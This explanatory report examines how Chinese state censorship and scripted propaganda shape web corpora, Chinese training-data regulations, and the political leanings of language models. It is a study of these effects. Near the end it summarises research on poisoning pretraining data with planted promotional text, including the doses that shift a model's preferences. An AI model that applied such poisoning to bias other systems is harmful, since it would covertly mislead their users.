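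The researchers then built classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of classifier, but the errors differed. For example, a simple classifier that used Baidu Baike marked as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers marked it as positive. The gap between the two versions on headlines about freedom shrank from 0.13 with the simplest classifier to 0.04 with the most accurate, so better classifiers may depend less on such associations.

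This evidence doesn't isolate censorship as the cause. Chinese Wikipedia, which people in mainland China can't easily open, has different editors from Baidu Baike, which they use every day, and the two groups might disagree about democracy even without censorship. Yang and Roberts acknowledge this, and add that censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know. Chinese Wikipedia was the closest thing they could find to an uncensored Baidu Baike.

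### The disappearance of older pages

In May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan reported that nearly everything posted on Chinese news portals, blogs, forums and social media between 1995 and 2005 was no longer available. *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (Yuan, 2024) brought the claim to an international audience. In He Jiayan's best-known example, a Baidu search for Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, returned only one article from 1998 to 2005. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing* also describes this search. Missing search results are weak evidence, since a search engine can omit pages that still exist, but He Jiayan found similar gaps with Google and Bing. Censors soon removed his post.

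Much of this loss has commercial causes. On 16 September 2026 the internet company Sina shut down Sina Cloud, which had hosted nearly 10 million small applications, blogs and personal sites, according to *新浪云服务宣布关停后，一场迄今为止“最大的互联网抢救行动”启动，抢救近700TB相关数据* (Beijing News 新京报, 2026). Volunteers organised to rescue nearly 700 terabytes of data, including old videos.

But even when pages disappear for non-political reasons, the loss can have a political effect. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, describes investigative journalism becoming more common in China from the late 1980s to the 2000s, and tighter control since Xi took power in 2012. If the older pages disappear, more of the remaining text comes from the stricter period. Common Crawl can preserve some of the lost pages, though by early 2024 its archives covered only 17 years.

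### How one script reaches many newspapers

The government also supplies its own articles. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan, Roberts and Stewart, 2025) defines scripted propaganda as the forced reprinting of government-written articles with light changes. Central authorities, usually the party's Publicity Department, tell newspapers to carry an article, and the newspapers print it as part of their ordinary coverage.

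The researchers found these articles by looking for near-identical text in at least 10 of 46 newspapers on the same day, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. Newspapers also share articles voluntarily, but weather reports and football results, which are commonly syndicated, rarely appeared in such large clusters. On 90% of days from 2012 to 2022, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least some scripted text. Scripted text rose from about 5% to about 20% of their front pages, and newspapers made fewer and fewer changes to it.

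Scripted articles are most common on the topics the party most wants to control. They made up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy and 19.9% of those on national politics and ideology, but only 4.1% of those on livelihood issues. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, 708 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all of these were scripted. Coverage didn't surge until 21 January 2020, two days before the Wuhan lockdown. Chinese newspaper text about the disease from the weeks before the surge is therefore almost entirely the official account.

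Commercial websites that want to carry political news have a reason to repeat official text, because copying from approved sources can keep them out of trouble. China's internet regulator has published a list of these sources since 2015. China Media Project describes the list as a way to limit the sharing of reports from outlets without close party or government ties. On the portal Sina.com, about 10% of homepage articles between 2012 and 2019 were scripted.

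### From Chinese websites to training corpora

Western developers collect this text along with everything else. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 domains, including Chinese government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. The crawl therefore reaches almost all of these sites, but the count doesn't show how much text it takes from each, because a domain with one archived page counts the same as one with a million.

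Ahmed and colleagues also trained a classifier that distinguished sanitized Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy. Censored text therefore has recognisable patterns that a language model could learn too, although accuracy alone can't show whether the classifier detected censorship or some other difference between the sources. The researchers then looked for such patterns in popular chatbots' answers by asking the same questions in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Every model tested showed some censorship bias. When asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described oppression, mass detention and genocide.

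The most thorough investigation, by Waight and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and consists of six linked studies. The first measures state-coordinated text in an open corpus, and the second tests for traces of it in commercial models. The third trains a small model on such text to see whether its answers change. The fourth and fifth compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, first with the researchers' questions and then with those of real users. The sixth extends the comparison to 37 countries with different levels of press freedom. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations. For example, Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China, which would make a model's Chinese answers more favourable even without state influence. They argue that state influence explains all six results better than any other single explanation.

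### Study 1: counting official text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues compared the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two sets of state-coordinated text. CulturaX is an open collection of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, drawn from Common Crawl, then cleaned and deduplicated. The first set of state-coordinated text was 530,694 scripted newspaper articles from the earlier study. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought and that Alibaba reportedly developed with the Publicity Department. Removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles across the two sets.

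The comparison relies on sequences of five consecutive words. Independent writers often share a short phrase, but seldom many five-word sequences. The researchers represented each document by its sequences and calculated the cosine similarity between documents. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

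The team counted two documents as a match if the result was at least 0.2. Two articles with 400 sequences each would need to share 80 of them.

They chose this threshold by asking two research assistants to judge pairs of documents. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Both figures were higher for more similar pairs. The assistants judged only scripted newspaper articles, but texts from the app are probably similar enough for the result to apply to them too.

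By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Even if 14.4% of the matches were false, the higher of the two error rates, the share would still be 1.4%. These documents remained after duplicates were removed, which suggests that deduplication does not remove official text once websites have embedded it in different pages.

This text is more common in documents about politics than the overall share suggests. Among documents that mentioned the party, its leaders or other political subjects on the researchers' list, the match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%. It was highest for plenums of the Central Committee, the meetings at which the party's leadership sets policy. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. As a further check, the researchers used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's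 evening news. Match rates were higher, but sensitive subjects again matched more often than others.

Waight and colleagues report that the 3.1 million matches with official text are about 41 times the number of CulturaX documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, and 16 times the number from Baidu's. The Wikipedia comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it counts official text found anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only from one web address. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer measure, official text is still about 12 times as common, even though the Wikipedia collection they used was slightly larger than the official one.

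Only 12.2% of the matches came from a known Chinese government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The sites with the most matches include Xinhua and the Beijing party committee's news site, but also a fiction site and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. If those shares hold for the whole corpus, blocking every government and news domain on the researchers' list would only lower the match rate from 1.64% to about 1.56%. The list is probably incomplete, but it includes 3,383 news websites.

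Most matches share only passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, often because a web page combines several unrelated texts. Waight and colleagues think official wording more commonly enters the corpus because government offices and websites repeat standard language without being told to carry a particular article. The 1.64% figure therefore measures the spread of the state's language more than the circulation of specific scripts. It would also include a page that quoted an official speech at length to attack it.

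The method can also miss text shaped by the state. A page of 400 sequences that quotes a single 22-word sentence from an article of the same length has a similarity of only 0.045. Even a complete reprint falls below the threshold if it is part of a page more than 25 times as long as the article. The method also misses paraphrases, translations, and articles in which journalists adopt the official view in their own words. The scripted articles cover only 2012 to 2022 and represent a small part of the state's influence on the media.

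The largest omission is deleted text. If censors removed half of the criticism of a party congress from the web, the balance of views would change a great deal, but the number of matches would stay the same and their share would rise only slightly.

### Study 2: official phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for evidence in the text that the companies' models could reproduce. Language models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that occur many times. If a model can complete an unusual sentence correctly, that sentence was probably in its training text.

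The researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and a similar number that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each sequence to five models and compared each continuation with the real ending. To allow for small differences, they counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer text. They treated a sequence as memorised if the result was below 0.4. If the longer text has 20 characters, that allows up to seven changes.

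Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases passed this test, a rate at least as high as that for ordinary web phrases. This is a demanding comparison, because the memorised web phrases include standard disclaimers about copyright and responsibility for content, which many Chinese sites repeat. The official phrases that passed include a formula about following Xi's thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses", a set of loyalties that the party expects of its members. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, but the team has since replicated the result with models that were new when the paper appeared.

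The researchers estimated that the official phrases were less predictable, on average, than the web phrases, which makes it less likely that the models simply guessed them. But a model could have learned a slogan from a speech or a government notice without training on a scripted newspaper article. To check whether the models had trained on whole articles, the researchers repeated the test with longer sequences and with randomly chosen short paragraphs from widely reprinted scripts. The models reproduced some of these too.

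The percentages do not measure how much official text the companies used, because Waight and colleagues chose phrases that a model was especially likely to have memorised. By one estimate they cite, an open model with 6 billion parameters could recite only about 1% of its training data. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain because the models refused to complete an average of 63 official phrases and 40 ordinary ones, which the researchers left out.

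## What do Chinese rules require of training data?

Chinese developers draw on the same censored web as everyone else, and the government also regulates what content from it and from foreign sites they may train on. Only some of these rules are legally binding, but ignoring the others is risky because they describe what a developer should be able to show the regulator when seeking approval for a product.

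### Which rules are binding

The main binding regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. It covers services for the public in mainland China, but not research or internal company tools. As Pan and Xu explain, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve ideals that the party promotes, among them patriotism, harmony and democracy. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers must ensure that their training data are lawful. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

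The Measures are vague about how to comply. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied percentages and test procedures. A company that files a service assesses itself against each clause and submits a report signed by at least three managers. It may report that it does not meet a clause if it explains why. One clause banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. Read literally, this excluded Chinese Wikipedia and every other site blocked by the Great Firewall.

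The market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards agency (SAC) then turned the document into a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its training-data section does not repeat the ban on blocked information, so a developer may be able to use a blocked site that passes the other checks. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended. When the standard was still a draft, Bit Wise explained in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that it would not be legally binding but might become binding in practice, because companies have to document their compliance when they apply for approval. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, are listed as drafters of the standard, as is a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

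A second recommended standard, GB/T 45652, covers only training data and took effect on the same day. Its draft, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required developers to record the web address of every site they collect from and label each sample with its origin. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*, the final version requires records that an auditor can trace.

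A newer binding regulation goes further for AI companions, which simulate a personality for continuing emotional interaction. Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer them have had to train them on data that comply with socialist core values. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists general question-answering and work assistants among the exemptions. An earlier draft would also have required the datasets to reflect traditional Chinese culture, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described turning such a requirement into concrete checks as a major challenge.

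| Rule | Date | Status | Main requirement for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Binding | Data must be lawful |
| TC260 technical document | February 2024 | Guidance for filing | At most 5% bad content per source; nothing that China blocks |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Recommended | Same 5% limit; no clause on blocked information |
| GB/T 45652 | November 2025 | Recommended | Traceable records of data processing |
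| Rules for AI companions | July 2026 | Binding | Data must comply with socialist core values |

### How the standard selects text

Under GB/T 45654-2025, a developer checks a random sample of each source before collecting from it, either by hand, with keywords or with a classifier. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the text from each source again and applies the same limit, then filters the remaining text to remove individual items with such content.

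Evaluators manually check a sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use keywords and classifiers to check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked this way must be acceptable.

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a news site that has 200,000, and 60 of them (6%) fail. The developer then can't collect any of the site, including the roughly 188,000 pages that would have passed, and so loses sports reports and recipes as well as political articles. If 40 pages (4%) had failed, the developer could have collected the site, filtered out about 8,000 pages and kept 192,000.

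The standard sets no minimum size for this sample, and the result from a small sample depends partly on chance. If 4% of a site's pages fail, a sample of 100 pages would exceed the limit about one time in five.

A "source" can be a domain, a company that supplies data, or an entire open dataset, and the choice of unit can determine whether the same pages can be used. For example, suppose an open dataset contains 100 equally large sites, 20 of which have a failure rate of 10% while the rest have none. Its overall rate is 2%, so a developer can use it and filter out only the failing pages. A developer that crawled the same sites one by one would have to give up all 20. But if a dataset's overall rate is 6%, the developer cannot use any of it, including the harmless sites.

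Developers also need several sources for each language, but these need not represent a range of opinions. Developers who need foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio, and a corpus with no foreign data is also acceptable under its evaluation procedure. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

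The standard also bars developers from collecting pages that a site's robots.txt file disallows. A Chinese developer that follows it therefore cannot collect text from news sites that disallow its crawler, even if they would pass the 5% test.

### What counts as illegal or unhealthy

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 types of risk, of which 29 count towards the 5% limit. Eight of those 29 are violations of socialist core values, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity or social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other 21 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as defamation or breaches of privacy. A site can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to politics. Bit Wise notes that Chinese developers already struggle to find high-quality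 text free of pornography.

The political categories are broad, however. The appendix lists false information separately, does not define "harming the national image", and makes no exception for accurate reports, so an article about police abuse could count even if every fact in it is correct.

The keyword list that developers use for filtering covers only the eight types under core values and the nine types of discrimination. It must contain at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each type under core values and 100 for each type of discrimination, and developers should update it weekly. Bit Wise takes this emphasis as a sign that political control is the standard's priority. A developer that deletes every document containing a keyword also deletes official rebuttals of the forbidden claims.

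The political categories probably exclude more foreign than domestic text, because censors have already removed much of the offending material from Chinese sites. The categories also apply in every language. A Chinese developer can leave an English article about the Tiananmen crackdown out of its corpus, even though China's censors can't delete it from a foreign website.

This complicates Pan and Xu's comparison of answers in English and Chinese. If a Chinese model does badly in both languages, the developer could have caused this by filtering its English training text or by post-training, and the comparison can't show which.

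### What the finished model must do

The same standard also regulates the model's answers. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each type of risk under core values and discrimination. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet the target just by placing a filter between the model and the user. The standard suggests further training on safety examples.

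Models may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content. Developers prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. With 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 (5%) from the second. Pan and Xu measured refusal rates much higher than 5% for some Chinese models, but they had mostly chosen the questions for their sensitivity.

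The test questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoided these subjects would fail the refusal test, and one whose answers harmed the national image could fail the content test. The easiest way to pass both is to give answers acceptable to the government. A model can learn such answers from a corpus full of official text or in post-training.

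### What is known of enforcement

Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reports that almost nobody had done so. The authorities also test models before release, and provincial offices of the CAC often require higher scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises developers to make sure a model refuses 97% of the questions it should refuse, rather than 95%.

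Training data are harder to inspect. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data to their source are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

The CAC also runs periodic campaigns, including one that Wininger describes in *China Launches Special Campaign*, which began on 30 April 2025 and was to last three months. According to the CAC's account of the results, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling. This is a rare public example of a named company changing its training sources under official pressure. The quoted passage does not identify the sources or explain what was wrong with them. They may have had nothing to do with politics, because the campaign also targeted copyright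 and privacy violations.

The CAC's next campaign, launched in April 2026, included training data from the start. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the CAC planned to examine the registration of models and the security of their training datasets. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reports that in the first phase, the authorities took nine illegal open-source datasets offline, and DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies while it collects and prepares data. DeepSeek's change was meant to prevent tampering, so it isn't evidence of political filtering.

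By September, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training and output content, according to the regulator's statement in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The statement doesn't explain what the companies now exclude.

Compliance still seems patchy. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported that more than 60% of the AI companies police had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, notes that the bureau did not disclose how many companies it had checked. Сизов (2026), in *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту*, adds that one leading developer had failed to supervise the training and qualifications of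 its outsourced data labellers. The figure can't show how often developers ignore the 5% limit, because a company could have these problems and still filter political text thoroughly.

### What developers disclose

In an unusually open article from April 2024, which Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked regulators not to control training data too tightly and to rely more on restricting what models produce. It made exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets. The national security exception could still justify a good deal of political filtering. Regulators have so far kept controls on both training data and outputs. The case for filtering training data, which Chinese industry analysts call "safe in, safe out", is that a model trained without unwanted content should be less likely to produce it.

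Some developers may leave part of the selection to others by using text collections that are already curated. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) presents a September 2026 announcement of one such collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. Cowhig suspects that its makers filter out ideologically unwelcome material but offers no direct evidence.

Even published safety test results are scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run more tests without publishing the results.

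The most useful evidence would be the companies' own records. During the approval process, developers give the authorities their keyword lists, labelling rules and test questions. GB/T 45654-2025 requires them to tell users about a service's limitations and the models behind it, but not about the sources of its training data. A company that followed both standards would have the results of its source checks and a list of the sites it then used. Researchers could use those records to count how many sources it rejected for political content. Otherwise, they can't tell how far a Chinese model's corpus differs from the uncensored parts of the web, or how much of the difference comes from these rules.

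## Does slanted text make a slanted model?

Western web corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and Chinese web text contains a lot of official writing. This doesn't prove that the text causes a model's political answers, because developers also change those answers in post-training. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change only the training text and compare the resulting models. Most researchers can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they usually train an existing base model a little more.

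### Further training on partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They assembled six collections of text of about the same size. Three held news from left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning outlets, and three held posts from left-leaning, right-leaning or non-political Reddit communities. They used established media sources to learn how ordinary political writing affects a model, and they removed text that a classifier marked as hateful to avoid creating hateful models.

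The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa can only fill gaps in a text, so they gave it a sentence with the verb missing ("I ... with this statement") and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which another model classified as agreement or disagreement.

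Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Left-leaning Reddit posts produced the most striking change, taking RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other changes were small. For RoBERTa, Feng and colleagues report an average change in the social score of 1.60 points for forum posts and 0.64 for news. Movements in opposite directions probably cancel out in these averages, since a single 6-point change among three collections would be enough to give an average of 2.

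The team also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text, with more passes through it. The economic score stayed near the centre, and the social score never came close to either end of the scale. This may be because the original training corpus was much larger than the added text.

In most cases, text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did. In one exception, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from after the inauguration than after training on earlier ones, which may reflect hostility to economic elites among Trump's supporters.

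The added text also affected tasks that don't involve giving a political opinion. The team trained four partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. The two trained on left-leaning text scored about 90% on hate speech against Black people, and the two trained on right-leaning text scored 88% to 89%. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning versions scored slightly higher. In a similar test on misinformation, each side's versions were more likely to flag false claims from the other side's news outlets.

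### Further training on Chinese state news

In the third of their six studies, Waight and colleagues used the same approach to test for state influence. They chose Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, partly because its training data included very little Chinese. The model was therefore unlikely to have been trained on much Chinese state media already.

The researchers trained the model separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, which newspapers print on government orders; unscripted news from the same state-controlled press; and a sample of general web pages from CulturaX. They removed anything from the web sample that closely resembled official text. They also paired each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and on the same broad topic, and dropped the 13% or so of scripted articles that had no match. This limits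 the chance that a difference in subject explains the results, though the topics were as broad as "business and finance".

Each version of the model trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400. They then post-trained every copy and the original model on the same set of about 6,700 example answers, mostly in English, so that each could answer questions. Finally, they asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. If it chose the copy's answer 50% of the time, that would mean the added training had made no difference.

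After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of 144 questions, with a margin of error between 6 and 7 percentage points. The examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, while Llama 2's original training used about 2 trillion.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The effect of general web pages is hard to interpret. They may contain official views in words that the team's filter could not recognise, or Chinese speakers may simply write more warmly about their own country. Comparing the two kinds of news is more informative, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. The stronger effect of scripted news suggests that scripting adds to the general slant of the Chinese press.

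Two of the questions give an idea of the size of the change. The answers below, in summary, come from the original model and from the three versions after all 64,000 examples:

| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | Yes, to a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
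| Unscripted state news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval and many rules are unfair |
| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The answers on elections don't follow the overall pattern neatly. The version trained on unscripted state news was arguably more critical than the original model. The version trained on general web pages described China as having a multi-party system, although no other party may compete with the Communist Party for power. The project page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* lets readers compare more of the answers.

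The 80% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how favourable the answers were. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, taken alone, reflected positively on China. Scripted news again had the largest effect. GPT-4o could itself be slanted, but when the researchers used human ratings to correct its ratings in their fourth study, the results hardly changed. That check used answers from commercial models, so it only indirectly supports the ratings here.

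The change carried over to other languages. Answers to the same questions in Traditional Chinese also became much more favourable. The effect was nearly as clear in Japanese and weaker in Korean. Of the three, Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with Simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. A model uses the same stored values for a token in every language, so training that changes what it associates with a character in Chinese can also change its Japanese answers. Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese answers changed less. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. Answers about other countries changed much less, which suggests that the training had not just made the model more positive about governments in general.

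Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and reached the same conclusions, including that the effect spreads to other languages. The results also changed little when they adjusted a setting that limits how much of the model the training can alter. But the effect shrank for all three kinds of text when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Post-training in the language of the questions may therefore weaken what a model learned from the news.

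### How does this compare with training from scratch?

The 80% figure describes this experiment and doesn't estimate how far state media has changed commercial models. Text used late in training usually affects a model more than earlier text, and the scripted news came after nearly everything else. It was also the only text in the added training, whereas in CulturaX 1.64% of the Chinese documents match official text, and a developer would mix these with trillions of tokens on other subjects. Llama 2's original data contained little Chinese, which made the experiment cleaner but left little to counteract the new text. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

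Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, avoided some of these problems by training small models from scratch. They mixed tiny amounts of planted text into ordinary web pages from Dolma 3. The text wasn't political. It praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then compared the probabilities of two statements that were identical except that the companies' names had changed places. A model with no preference would favour the planted company about half the time. The results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, were:

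| Planted share of the training tokens | Base model favours the planted company | The same model after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One planted token in every 100,000 moved the base model by 11 percentage points. This makes sense if a model mainly learns the proportions of views within a subject. Few web pages compare Boeing with Airbus for pilot comfort, so a few planted ones can make up much of the corpus's text on the question. The corpus already contains many documents about abortion, so the same amount of planted text on that subject would probably have less effect.

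Most of the effect disappeared after post-training on general chat and safety examples, none of which mentioned the planted preference. At the highest dose, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept 14%. The remaining differences in the largest model are only 2 or 3 points and don't rise steadily with the dose, so some of them may be due to chance. Commercial models are far larger than any in this experiment and go through far more extensive post-training.

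### Do models agree with their own corpora?

It is also possible to compare existing models with the text that developers used to train them. This method covers complete training runs, but it can't establish cause, because nobody has changed the text. Ceron and colleagues compared three families of open models with their corpora on eight policy issues. They scored each corpus on each issue as

score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

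In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of (1,061 − 313) / (1,061 + 313), or 0.54. On restricting migration, with 459 documents in favour and 533 against, the score is −0.07. Neutral documents don't count, so a corpus with only 13 relevant documents, ten in favour and three against, would get almost the same score on environmental protection as the Pile.

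To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They worded each statement six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, and combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions. They ran each combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. A model that wavered between support and opposition would score near 0.

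The researchers then calculated Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model | Training text | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
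| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average r is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involve versions of one model. The average is 0.82 if we compare only each family's base model with its main corpus. The result for Pythia is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. With only eight issues, r has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pythia also slightly favoured restricting migration, while the documents in its corpus leaned slightly the other way.

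The small number of issues also explains the wide confidence intervals. The true correlation for Falcon 2 could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. Leaving out one issue at a time changed the correlations little, except for Pythia, so no single issue seems to be responsible for the other models' high correlations.

A high correlation can also arise without a close match. The eight issues include policies that the left tends to support, such as more social welfare, and policies that it tends to oppose, such as restricting migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will score higher on the first group than on the second, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose that both average 0.5 on four issues and −0.5 on the other four, and that their scores vary around these averages independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected correlation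 is still about 0.86.

The correlation r also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans, because doubling all of the model's scores would leave r unchanged. A model could therefore lean much more strongly than its corpus and still have a correlation of 0.9 with it.

It is also hard to trace a model's views to a particular corpus, because the corpora used before post-training have such similar profiles that a model trained on one would probably match the others almost as well. A better test would need corpora with clearly different politics. Law and order had one of the weakest scores in most of the corpora, and most of the models' answers showed no strong view on it either, which suggests a closer connection between the text and the models. But Ceron and colleagues say their results don't show that changing the data would change a model's answers proportionally.

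### Do models match the public instead?

Web text and models may both simply reflect what people think. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing eight models with five corpora and with a survey of Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each survey question. In one case, 77.4% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers asked each model every question 30 times and compared the share of answers that supported the Court with the corresponding figures for the public and the corpora.

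The clearest results come from two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study whose exact pretraining corpus, Dolma, was available. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. At the higher figure, differences in the corpus statistically account for about 40% of the differences in the model's answers. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with public opinion.

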